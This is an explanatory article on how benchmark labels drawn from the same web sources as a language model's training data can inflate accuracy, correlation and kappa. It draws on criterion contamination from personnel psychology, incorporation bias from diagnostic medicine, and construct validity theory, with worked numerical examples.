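# Benchmarks whose labels share a source with training data: what agreement between model and label measures

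## What it means for labels and training data to share a source

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. For many benchmarks, the answers come from the web, such as a forum's verdict on a family quarrel, the star rating on a product review, a tally of votes, or a dictionary entry. Language models learn from much of the same web. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure or has learned how one particular source tends to answer.

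### Pretraining on web text

Developers build a language model mainly through pretraining, in which the model is given a very large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. Any regularity that helps predict the next token lowers the error, whether or not anyone intended the model to learn it. For example, if shop pages tend to print "2/5" under a complaint about a broken zip, a model that links such complaints to low numbers will predict those pages better than a model that does not. A page that pairs an opinion with a score is in effect a worked example of how to score that opinion.

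Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, describes the usual training mix as mostly Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of public web pages, plus computer code, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. Common Crawl pages make up 85.3% of Dolma, a training set of three trillion tokens that the research institute AI2 published in full. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, growing by 3 to 5 billion a month, and notes that it excludes pages behind a login, and therefore much of social media. Open forums and public review sites don't require a login to read, so a crawler can copy their texts and ratings together.

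Developers collect training data up to a date called the training cutoff. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, with a cutoff of September 30, 2024. Companies usually disclose the cutoff and perhaps the number of tokens, but seldom the detailed contents. Barolo points out that even developers who release a model's parameters often don't release its training data. For most models, outsiders therefore cannot look up whether a given page was in the training text and have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

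After pretraining, developers also train models on examples of instructions carried out well, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, count the text from all these stages as training data. That is the right choice here, because ratings from a pool of paid annotators can shape a model just as a web page can.

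### Items, labels and where labels come from

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and treats each as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Each problem is an item, and its stored answer is the label. Psychologists call the phenomenon a construct, meaning an ability or property that a test's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly. They can see that a model wrote "42", but they have to infer its reasoning ability from many such answers. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, so anything peculiar about their labels directly affects the result.

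Who supplied a label matters when the label is somebody's judgement, such as the tone of a review or who was right in a quarrel. It hardly matters for a school sum, because anyone can check the answer by arithmetic.

Some labels come from experts. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, report that researchers often treat expert annotations as the truth, or "gold labels". *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends recruiting annotators through platforms for doctors or lawyers for specialised topics, and through crowdsourcing sites such as Prolific for general work. Where several annotators judge the same item, teams often keep the majority answer, which Harvey and colleagues call a "silver label". Votes are a looser form of human label, as when people compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one. Labels can also come from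 models. *AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents judge the work of other agents, took some of its labels from a majority vote of six language models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, describe labels that come from how an item was produced, with nobody judging the item itself. For instance, a researcher might instruct a model to write an exaggerated claim and file the output under "exaggerated" without anyone reading it.

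The easiest labels to collect are judgments that people have already published on the web. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002) chose film reviews for *Thumbs up?*, an early study of sentiment, partly for this reason. Reviewers often end with a star or number rating that a program can extract, so the researchers didn't have to label anything by hand. They took reviews from a newsgroup archive, removed the ratings from the text, and kept 752 negative and 1,301 positive reviews by 144 people.

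Whatever its origin, a label is a measurement of the construct and comes with error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write it as a sum:

label = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the true value for the item, β is error from the item itself (an ambiguous sentence, for example), ρ is the annotator's lasting tendency, and σ is the noise of the occasion, such as tiredness. Taking the average or majority of many annotators reduces σ, and it reduces ρ to the extent that their tendencies cancel out. It doesn't remove error from a habit they all share. Harvey and colleagues similarly note that annotators may agree because they all misread the concept in the same way.

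Such shared habits are a particular problem when the model could have learned them. Labels and training data share a source when the same body of text, community or labelling process shaped both.

### Accuracy, correlation and kappa

Agreement is how closely a model's outputs match the labels. Researchers report it in three main ways, the simplest of which is accuracy, the share of items on which the output and label are the same.

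Where the labels are numbers, researchers often use Pearson's correlation, r. For each item, take how far the model's number x lies from the model's average, and how far the label y lies from the labels' average. Multiply the two, add up the products over all items, and rescale:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation r runs from −1 to +1. It is high when the model's numbers rise and fall with the labels, even if the two are never equal. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives the example of a heart-rate monitor that always reads 10 beats too high but correlates perfectly with an accurate one. Similarly, a model that gives every film one star fewer than the reviewer has r = 1 and an accuracy of zero.

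Cohen's kappa (κ) applies to categorical labels and corrects accuracy for the matches two raters would get by chance.

| | Label: positive | Label: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: positive | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Model: negative | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Model and label match on 75 + 15 = 90 reviews, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.90. Both call 80% of the reviews positive. If each had handed out its verdicts at random in those proportions, they would have matched on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the reviews, which is the chance agreement pₑ. Then

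κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

If half the labels and half the model's answers had been negative, the same 90% agreement would have given κ = 0.80. A program that always answers "positive" would get 80% accuracy on the reviews in the table but a κ of zero, because κ corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions of "chance" for this formula, including a fair coin and the one used in the calculation above, a coin weighted by how often each rater gives each label. All of them describe raters who ignore the item, so a model that relies on the wrong feature of the item can still have a κ near 1.

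### Ninety per cent on film reviews

Suppose researchers build a benchmark from several thousand reviews on a single film site. They label four- and five-star reviews positive and one- and two-star reviews negative, remove the stars, and have a language model predict each label. The model's pretraining text included millions of reviews with their stars, many from the same site. The model gets 90% of the labels right, and the researchers conclude that it can infer how much a person liked a film.

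The invented example closely resembles a real dataset. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, released 50,000 labelled reviews from the film site IMDb. Reviews with scores of 4 or less out of 10 were labelled negative, and those with 7 or more were labelled positive. They put half the reviews in a training set and half in a test set, with no film in both, so that a program could gain little by memorising the names of well-liked films. This was a sensible precaution for programs that learn only from the training half, but it offers no protection once a model's pretraining has covered the open web, where the reviews in both halves came from.

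The model in the invented case may have reached its 90% by having memorized these very reviews and their ratings. The test items omit the stars, but the site shows each review and its stars on the same page. If that page was in the training text, a distinctive opening sentence may be enough for the model to reproduce the rating. This is the familiar worry about copied test items. A model could reach 90% this way without being able to recognize opinion at all, even if the site had assigned its stars at random.

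The model may instead have learned how reviewers on that site word a four-star review. Perhaps four-star reviews there open with the director's earlier work and close with one small complaint, while one-star reviews run to two lines in capitals. Such a habit is a source convention, meaning that it helps to predict the label but is not the construct the label is meant to measure. Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, looked for frequent words that fell mostly into one rating class in a single critic's reviews. Some were predictable, such as "tedious" for a poor film. Another was "jennifer", which marked the second-best of four classes and referred to many different people of that name. Critics also use the star scale differently. Pang and Lee quote the review site Rotten Tomatoes, according to which 2.5 stars out of 4 from Roger Ebert was always a negative verdict, while 2 out of 5 from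 Eric Lurio could be a positive one. A model that has learned these conventions will predict stars better than a reader who knows only how much each critic enjoyed the film.

The remaining possibility is that the model can predict how much people liked a film from what they write, as the makers said. If so, it should also work on a letter to a friend, or on reviews from a site where people write quite differently.

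Three models that each relied on just one of these would score the same on the benchmark but differently elsewhere. Recall would not help with a review posted yesterday. The site's conventions would still help there, but much less with the letter. A real score may also reflect a mixture of these. If a model recalls 60 reviews out of 100 and gets 30 of the other 40 right from their wording, its accuracy is 90%, but it would be about 75% on reviews that were not in its training data.

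### The paths between model and label

A causal diagram makes the difference more exact. An arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. How much the reviewer liked the film affects the stars, so an arrow runs from construct to label. The site also affects the stars, through its regular reviewers and their customs, so another arrow runs from source to label. The site supplied some of the pretraining text, which shaped the model, so arrows run from source to training data and from training data to model. How much the reviewer liked the film also affected the wording of the review, which is the model's input, so a final arrow runs from construct to input.

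The model's output can therefore match the label in two ways. In the first, the reviewer's liking, which is the construct, influences both the review and the stars, and the model infers it from the review. In the second, the source influences both the stars and the model. Output and label then agree because they have a common cause, and they could agree even if the model detected nothing of what the reviewer felt. Recall and convention both produce agreement in this second way, recall through a single page and convention through habits found across thousands of pages.

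A review site's customs can raise a model's score this way only if they influence both the model's training data and the star ratings used as labels. Psychologists call the influence on the labels criterion contamination, meaning that something other than the construct being measured affects the standard used to check a test. If the customs affect the ratings but never reached the model, they are noise that it cannot predict, and they tend to lower its score. Customs that the model learned in training do not help its score if they have no influence on the ratings.

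The causal diagram also depends on who assigns the label. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) offers a test: whether editing the item beforehand would have changed the annotation. Editing a review could change the rating guessed by a paid annotator who reads it, so an arrow runs from text to label. That annotator has only the text and general knowledge from which to infer the reviewer's feelings. For the reviewer's own star rating, the answer varies. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) distinguishes reviewers who settle on a rating and then write to justify it from those who arrive at a rating by weighing up the film in writing. In the first case, the rating was fixed before the text existed and may reflect things the text leaves out.

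Ludwig and colleagues require, for valid prediction, that a model's training data and the researcher's test sample have no overlap. That condition rules out recall but not shared conventions, since a review written yesterday shares no text with the training data and still follows the site's customs. Those conventions help someone who only wants to forecast that site's star ratings. But the benchmark's makers made a claim about telling how much people like films, so they need to know which path in the diagram produces the agreement. Accuracy, r and κ can't show this because they compare only the model's outputs with the labels.

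## Criterion contamination and how it raises a correlation

Personnel psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They design hiring tests and check them by correlating people's scores with a later measure of their job performance, called the criterion, such as a supervisor's rating. In a benchmark, each item corresponds to a worker, the model's output to the worker's test score, and the label to the supervisor's rating. A high correlation between scores and ratings is evidence for the test only if the ratings measure how well people do the job.

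### The criterion problem

Employers at first thought it obvious what they wanted to predict. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, describes early twentieth-century firms that had many accidents or high turnover and wanted tests to predict both problems. By the middle of the century, psychologists had run hundreds of studies comparing tests with criteria, and it had become clear that they took much more care over the tests. Critics accused them of using whichever criterion was easiest to get. Benchmark makers are tempted to use ratings already published on the web because these are also easy to get.

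*The theory and classification of criterion bias* (Brogden and Taylor, 1950) opens with a similar complaint that psychologists were known for insisting that tests be validated, but had given "little attention and less effort" to how to construct a criterion. Psychologists call this the criterion problem, and *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) traces its history from 1917.

Nobody can observe good work as a whole, which is the root of the problem. In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike called the complete goal of a selection or training programme the "ultimate criterion". The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991), in a volume on job performance in the US military, explains that any real measure only approximates this goal. Brown, in *Evaluating Criterion*, draws the ideal and actual criteria for an administrative assistant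 as two overlapping circles. Typing speed and punctuality lie in the overlap. Creativity and written communication lie only in the ideal circle, so the actual measure misses them. The assistant's attractiveness and how much the boss likes them lie only in the actual circle.

Criterion contamination is the part of a measure that doesn't belong to the ideal criterion. Brogden and Taylor's classification of faults in measures also includes criterion deficiency, which is the part of the ideal that the measure leaves out, and two others. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists all four in adapted form. The examples here are invented.

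| Fault | Meaning | In a supervisor's rating | In ratings of films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The criterion omits something relevant | The rating ignores how well an assistant writes | One star rating cannot show that a viewer loved the acting and hated the plot |
| Contamination | Something extraneous affects the criterion | The supervisor favours friends | A site's regulars mark down sequels even when they enjoyed them |
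| Scale-unit bias | Steps on the scale are unequal | "Fair" to "good" takes more improvement than "good" to "excellent" | Three stars to four takes more than four to five |
| Distortion | The parts have the wrong weights | Punctuality counts as much as quality of work | An average counts the sound as much as the story |

For years, the US military used a criterion that was both deficient and contaminated. It checked its entrance test, the ASVAB, mainly against recruits' training grades, which came largely from written tests. The National Research Council points out that such grades may depend more on verbal ability than the job does, which is contamination, and may leave out the handling of equipment, which is deficiency. An aptitude test that also depends on verbal ability will then tend to predict the grades better than it predicts job performance.

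Figures for Marine riflemen, in the same volume, illustrate how much the choice of criterion can matter. Researchers scored Marines on practical tasks and correlated each task score with the general aptitude score used to assign recruits to infantry jobs. The correlation was 0.51 for land navigation, 0.13 for live rifle fire and 0.02 for hand grenades. Some of this difference is noise, because rifle and grenade scores varied more between attempts. The standard correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the task's reliability (how well scores on two attempts correlate), still gives about 0.60 for navigation and 0.19 for rifle fire. The aptitude test could therefore look very useful or nearly useless, depending on whether navigation or shooting was the only criterion.

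### Raters who have seen the scores

Psychologists use "criterion contamination" in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, the test score influences the criterion. SIOP gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score in critical reasoning and then rates that employee's decision-making. The rating may depend on that score as much as on the employee's decisions.

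In the broad sense, criterion contamination is any extraneous influence on the criterion, whether or not it is connected to the test. Writers on validity also use the term construct-irrelevant variance. Ratings that depend on a worker's race, gender or appearance are contaminated in this sense even if the supervisor doesn't know about the test.

Some invented numbers show how the narrow kind works. A test correlates 0.6 with ability, and a supervisor who hasn't seen the scores gives ratings that correlate 0.5 with ability. If the test and the supervisor make unrelated errors, scores and ratings correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Put both on a scale where the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1. Now the supervisor sees each score and adds 0.4 of it to the rating. The covariance, which is the correlation before rescaling, rises to 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. The variance of the ratings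 rises to 1 + 0.4² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.30 = 1.40. The new correlation is therefore

0.70 / √1.40 ≈ 0.59

The test's correlation with the ratings has almost doubled because the ratings now contain the test's errors, even though the test measures ability no better than before. Someone who scored too low after sleeping badly now gets a lower rating as well, which counts as a successful prediction in the calculation.

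Seeing the test scores has made the supervisors' ratings more accurate. The ratings' correlation with ability has risen from 0.50 to about 0.63, because the scores contain some information about ability. An employer who wants accurate ratings therefore has a reason to show supervisors the scores, but has to hide them if the ratings will be used to check the test.

### Diagnostic tests that help to define the disease

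Medical researchers face the same choice when they evaluate a diagnostic test. They compare the test, called the index test, with a reference standard, the finding they accept as showing whether a patient has the disease. They usually report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. If researchers also use the index test to help decide who counts as having the disease, both figures are usually too high, a problem called incorporation bias.

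Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe a study that reported how well the blood protein troponin T predicts major cardiac events. These included heart attacks, which the study defined by a raised level of troponin T. They add in its defence that the study was mainly about a different protein. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reports a more extreme case. In all three police studies it reviews, the field sobriety test was both the index test and the reference test for impairment.

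The test result can also influence the reference standard through a person's judgement, as it did with the supervisor. A reader who knows that the index test was positive may search the reference scan harder for signs of disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this diagnostic review bias and distinguishes it from incorporation bias, while Kohn and colleagues treat it as a form of incorporation. Their example is a study in which two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure. The cardiologists didn't know the result of the blood test under study, but they did see each patient's chest x-ray. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the x-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues argue that this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight. A study that uses the doctor's diagnosis as its standard measures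 how well a test predicts that diagnosis, not how well it detects the disease.

A biased reference standard can also favour one test over another. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of studies of procalcitonin as a blood test for infection in newborns, found that in 10 of 18 studies the reference standard included a competing test, such as C-reactive protein. This gave the competing test an advantage unrelated to detecting infection. The psychologist Lee Cronbach warned in 1971 that a faulty criterion could make one predictor look better and another look worse.

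Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a test may look more effective than it is unless researchers interpret its results and establish the true diagnosis independently of each other. They thought that this independence, along with a broader choice of patients, might have prevented the early optimism about the cancer marker carcinoembryonic antigen and the disappointment that followed.

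The Catalog of Bias gives the usual advice, which is to keep the index test out of the reference standard. This has a drawback when no single test can settle the diagnosis. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, the plan for a trial comparing two kinds of bowel scan, relies on a panel of specialists to decide who has the disease. The trial may overstate the scans' accuracy if the panel sees them, but the panel may misdiagnose patients without them. The supervisor's ratings involve the same trade-off, since they became more accurate but less useful as a check on the test.

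### When the model has learned from the labellers

In those examples the test influenced the criterion. In machine learning, the people or pages that produced the criterion more often influence the model, because the model also learns from them.

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the labels were a human reading of the same image the model was given, or came from a source the reviewers couldn't establish. Human readers miss many lesions on ordinary dental x-rays, especially small ones and those deep in spongy bone. In one study of human cadavers, a single digital x-ray revealed 27% of the lesions confirmed by tissue examination, while a three-dimensional scan called CBCT revealed 89%. A model trained on x-ray readings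 learns to miss the same kinds of lesions, and when researchers test it against more such readings, every shared miss counts as a correct answer.

Alkhattab and Bokhary found one commercial platform that had been tested against both kinds of reference. Its sensitivity was 92.3% against the consensus of people reading the same images, and 47.9% against CBCT scans that readers interpreted blind. They offer the pair as an illustration, and it does not estimate how much shared images inflate sensitivity in general.

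Suppose that 100 of 200 teeth are diseased. A dentist reading x-rays finds 60 of the diseased teeth, misses 40, and never flags a healthy one, and these readings become the labels. One model reproduces the dentist's readings exactly. Another finds 80 of the 100 diseased teeth and also never flags a healthy one, but its misses are independent of the dentist's, so it finds 48 of the 60 teeth the dentist flagged and 32 of the 40 the dentist missed.

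| | Matches with the dentist's labels | Correct about the disease |
|---|---|---|
| The copying model | 200 of 200 (100%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| The independent model | 156 of 200 (78%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |

The independent model loses 32 points for diseased teeth that it found and the dentist overlooked. Kohn and colleagues give the general rule that, when the reference standard is imperfect, a test tends to look more accurate than it is if its errors correlate with the standard's, and less accurate if the errors are independent.

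A language model tested on web labels is at least partly like the copying model. The labels in the IMDb dataset date from 2011, so no later model can have influenced them, and anything the star ratings and the model have in common comes from the site.

A personnel psychologist can remove contamination in the narrow sense by hiding the test scores from supervisors, and a medical researcher can exclude the index test from the panel's evidence. But if annotators wrote a benchmark's labels in 2011, before the model existed, hiding the model's output from them changes nothing, because the model learned what it shares with the labels during training. The narrow form does occur in benchmarks, for instance when reviewers see a model's output before they correct a label. When several language models vote on the labels and researchers then test one of those models against the result, the test has incorporation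 bias in the literal medical sense.

Swapping x and y in the formula for r doesn't change the result, so a component shared by two sets of numbers raises their correlation whether the first set got it from the second, the second got it from the first, or both got it from another source.

### Two models and two sets of labels

Criterion contamination can put models in the wrong order, as the following example shows. Suppose the regulars on a film site mark down sequels whatever they thought of them. Let c, the construct, be how much a reviewer liked a film, and let s, the source convention, be how far the site's custom favours that film. For simplicity, c, s and all errors are unrelated to one another, and c, s and every score have variance 1.

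Label Y = 0.6c + 0.6s + error

Model A = 0.8c + error

Model B = 0.2c + 0.9s + error

The construct accounts for 0.6² = 0.36 of the label's variance, the convention for another 0.36, and error for the remaining 0.28. Because every score has variance 1, a score's weight on c is also its correlation with c. Model A's scores therefore correlate 0.8 with how much people liked the films, and Model B's correlate 0.2.

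Two of these scores can correlate only through ingredients that both contain. To get the correlation, multiply the two weights on each shared ingredient and add the products:

r(A, Y) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

r(B, Y) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.12 + 0.54 = 0.66

Model B does much better on the benchmark, although it hardly tracks the construct. Of its 0.66 correlation, 0.12 comes from the construct and 0.54 from the convention.

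Now suppose the researchers get labels for the same reviews from an unrelated source, perhaps by asking the reviewers in a private survey. The survey has a convention of its own, t, which is unrelated to c and s and which neither model has learned:

Label Z = 0.6c + 0.6t + error

r(A, Z) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

r(B, Z) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

Model A's correlation stays at 0.48 and Model B's falls from 0.66 to 0.12. Z is just as contaminated as Y, since a convention accounts for 36% of the variance in each. Z still ranks the models correctly because neither model shares its convention. The multitrait-multimethod matrix, a general method in psychology, is also based on comparing measurements from different sources.

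The convention in Y also lowers Model A's correlation with the label. Removing the convention and leaving the rest of Y unchanged reduces the label's variance from 1 to 0.36 + 0.28 = 0.64. Dividing the label by √0.64 = 0.8 restores the variance to 1 and raises the weight on c from 0.6 to 0.75. Model A's correlation with this cleaner label is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, and Model B's is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.

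| Correlation with | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| the construct c | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| the label without any convention | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| label Y, whose convention B has learned | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| label Z, whose convention neither has learned | 0.48 | 0.12 |

Adding the site's custom to the label lowered A's correlation from 0.60 to 0.48 and raised B's from 0.15 to 0.66. A can't predict the custom, so the custom adds to the label's variance but not to its covariance with A, and the correlation shrinks. Random error, which Brown counts as one kind of contamination, lowers every predictor's correlation in this way, as long as the predictor didn't influence the label.

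The same contamination can lower a correlation or raise it. Gottfredson notes that critics objected to sales volume as a criterion because it depends partly on conditions outside the worker's control. A salesperson with a rich district, for example, sells more. If districts are unrelated to test scores, differences between them make a good hiring test look worse than it is. But the test will look better if a manager gives the rich districts to the people who scored highest on it. The National Research Council, citing Brogden and Taylor, considers contamination most serious when the extraneous influences on the criterion correlate with the predictor.

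The convention can reverse the order of the two models even when it accounts for less than half as much of the label's variance as the construct does. If the label's weight on the construct stays at 0.6 and its weight on the convention is q, Model A's correlation with the label is still 0.48, and Model B's is 0.12 + 0.9q. The two are equal when q = 0.4, where the convention accounts for 16% of the label's variance and the construct for 36%. Model B has the higher correlation whenever q is above 0.4.

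A surprisingly high correlation can therefore be a reason to examine the criterion. In *When High Validity May Indicate a Faulty Criterion*, Gulliksen (1976) observed that test developers usually accept the available criterion as final and revise their tests to agree with it. Yet in many cases, a test that should have predicted the criterion well, judging by its content and earlier data, did badly, while a test that should have done badly did well. Changing the criterion had often reversed the results. In the worked example, benchmark developers who keep adjusting a model until it matches Y would be turning A into B.

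### Conventions that usually agree with the construct

In that example the convention was unrelated to how much people liked the films. In practice the two may be correlated, and then a model can score well by following the convention even if every label is correct. Suppose that on some site people who liked a film tend to write long reviews and people who disliked it short ones. A benchmark contains 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and every label correctly records whether the reviewer liked the film. Predicting the label from length alone gives the right answer for 850 reviews and the wrong one for the other 150.

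One model looks only at length. Another reads the opinion in the text, with 80% accuracy on both groups of reviews.

| Reviews answered correctly | Length fits the opinion (850) | Length misleads (150) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads only length | 850 | 0 | 850 (85%) |
| Model that reads the opinion | 680 | 120 | 800 (80%) |

The model that uses only review length scores five points higher than the model that uses the opinion expressed, even though it gets all 150 misleading reviews wrong. Its kappa is also higher. If each model labels half the reviews positive, kappa is 0.70 for the length model and 0.60 for the opinion model.

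The benchmark in this example is misleading because of which reviews it includes. Its labels are uncontaminated. If the researchers had chosen 150 reviews of each kind, the length model would have scored 50% and the opinion model would still have scored 80%. The same would happen on another site where length and opinion are unrelated.

Contaminated labels widen the gap. Suppose volunteers skimmed the reviews to assign the labels, and length misled them in 60 of the 150 misleading cases. The length model now matches 850 + 60 = 910 labels. The opinion model matches 680 of the ordinary reviews and 72 of the 90 misleading ones that the volunteers labelled correctly. It matches the 60 wrong labels only when it misclassifies the review, which happens 12 times. Its total is 764, so the length model's lead grows from 5 points to almost 15. Of the reviews counted as the opinion model's errors, 48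 are ones it classified correctly and the volunteers mislabelled.

A single accuracy figure hides all of this. Reporting accuracy separately for the 150 misleading reviews would reveal it if their labels are right, since one model scores 0% on them and the other 80%. But to pick out those reviews, a researcher must already suspect that length matters, and a model trained on a large part of the web may have learned conventions that nobody has thought to look for.

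## Construct validity: from agreement to a claim about ability

A psychologist who distrusts supervisors' ratings can sometimes find a better criterion, such as the number of parcels a worker sorts in an hour. Anxiety and moral judgement cannot be counted so simply, and every available criterion is itself an imperfect measure of them. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for these cases. They ask whether all the evidence together, not just agreement with one criterion, supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. The four main accounts of what this requires disagree about how to judge a model that has learned its source's habits.

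### A network of predictions

The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked out, between 1950 and 1954, what researchers should investigate before anyone publishes a test. Cronbach and Meehl explained the term at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They wrote that researchers need construct validity whenever they don't accept any single criterion as fully adequate.

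One of their examples is a psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity", which a researcher might use to check whether rigid patients tend to count the dots in a test drawing. The psychiatrist explains that one patient seemed easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, which tipped the rating towards "rigid". Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity. If the two measures correlate, the researcher can conclude that they have something in common, but has no reason to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the standard. A forum's verdict on a quarrel is likewise one more fallible reading of the story.

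Cronbach and Meehl's alternative is to test many predictions. They use the term "nomological network" for the set of laws that connect a construct to observable behaviour and to other constructs. In an invented example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly students think while receiving painful shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. They have almost no correlation with career aims or social class. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does.

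Varied successful predictions support a theory more than similar ones because each tests a largely separate part of it. A model's agreement with five benchmarks made from the same forum is closer to one successful prediction than to five. Predictions that don't depend on the forum's labels would provide better evidence. For example, a model that can judge conduct should also agree with people who have never visited the forum, and it should change its verdict when a decisive fact in the story changes.

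A correlation can also be too high to fit the theory. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence question whose answers correlated 0.95 with age among primary-school children, since some younger children should do better than some older ones. Similarly, if a model matches a forum's verdicts much more closely than careful outside readers do, the extra agreement may well come from the forum's habits.

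A poor criterion can still be a useful starting point. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child whose teachers called him stupid scored high, psychologists would trust the score and look for what had misled the teachers. In principle, we could likewise come to trust a model over the benchmark's labels and count its disagreements with them in its favour. But psychologists came to trust the scale because of evidence that didn't come from the teachers, and we would need evidence from outside the source that the labels share with the model's training data.

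### Two constructs and two label sources

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this reasoning into a procedure. They start from the point that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. They define reliability as agreement between very similar methods of measuring the same trait and validity as agreement between very different ones, with no sharp line between the two. Agreement between a forum's verdicts and a model that learned from that forum is closer to reliability than the word "benchmark" suggests.

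To separate trait from method, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates every pair of measures. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially (convergent validity). They should also correlate more highly than measures of different traits do, even when those measures share a method (discriminant validity).

Suppose forum regulars and survey respondents read the same stories about quarrels and rate how wrong and how rude the storyteller's conduct was. This gives two constructs, wrongness and rudeness, and two label sources, the forum and the survey. Suppose also that the forum's regulars rate storytellers who mention money as both more wrong and ruder than they otherwise would, and that the survey respondents have a weaker convention of their own.

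Forum label = 0.6 × construct + 0.7 × forum convention + error

Survey label = 0.8 × construct + 0.3 × survey convention + error

One rating is meant to measure the construct of wrongness, and the other the construct of rudeness. The two constructs have a correlation of 0.25, because rude people in these stories are a little more likely to be in the wrong. The conventions are unrelated to the constructs and to each other, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to everything else. Every construct, convention and label has variance 1.

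A model has also read the stories and estimated how wrong each storyteller was. It learned mostly from the forum:

Model's wrongness score = 0.2 × wrongness + 0.8 × forum convention + error

| | Forum: wrongness | Forum: rudeness | Survey: wrongness | Survey: rudeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum: wrongness | (0.85) | | | |
| Forum: rudeness | 0.58 | (0.85) | | |
| Survey: wrongness | 0.48 | 0.12 | (0.73) | |
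| Survey: rudeness | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.25 | (0.73) |
| Model: wrongness | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, meaning the correlation to expect if another group from the same source rated the same stories.

The forum's ratings of wrongness correlate 0.48 with the survey's ratings of wrongness, but 0.58 with the forum's own ratings of rudeness. This pattern reveals source variance. The constructs contribute 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.09 of the 0.58, and the dislike of people who mention money contributes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the survey, the two constructs correlate 0.25, well below 0.48.

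Forum users agree with one another more than survey respondents do (0.85 against 0.73), partly because they share the convention. A researcher who checked only reliability, meaning agreement among raters from the same source, would therefore choose the forum labels, which are the worse ones.

The model's correlation of 0.68 with the forum's wrongness labels is not enough to show that it can judge wrongness. In the same row, the model correlates almost as highly with the forum's rudeness labels, although it was not asked about rudeness, and hardly at all with the survey's wrongness labels. A model with a weight of 0.8 on wrongness and none on the convention would correlate 0.48 with the forum's wrongness labels, 0.12 with its rudeness labels and 0.64 with the survey's wrongness labels.

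The researcher needs both the second construct and the second source. If there were no rudeness labels and the model agreed with the forum but not with the survey, the survey might simply be poor. If there were no survey, the forum's wrongness and rudeness labels might correlate highly because wrong conduct is usually rude.

Real tables often look worse than this one. Campbell and Fiske reprint data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. The four most valid of the study's eight traits were courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Classmates' ratings of these four traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with one another, but each trait's rating correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with the word-association measure of the same trait.

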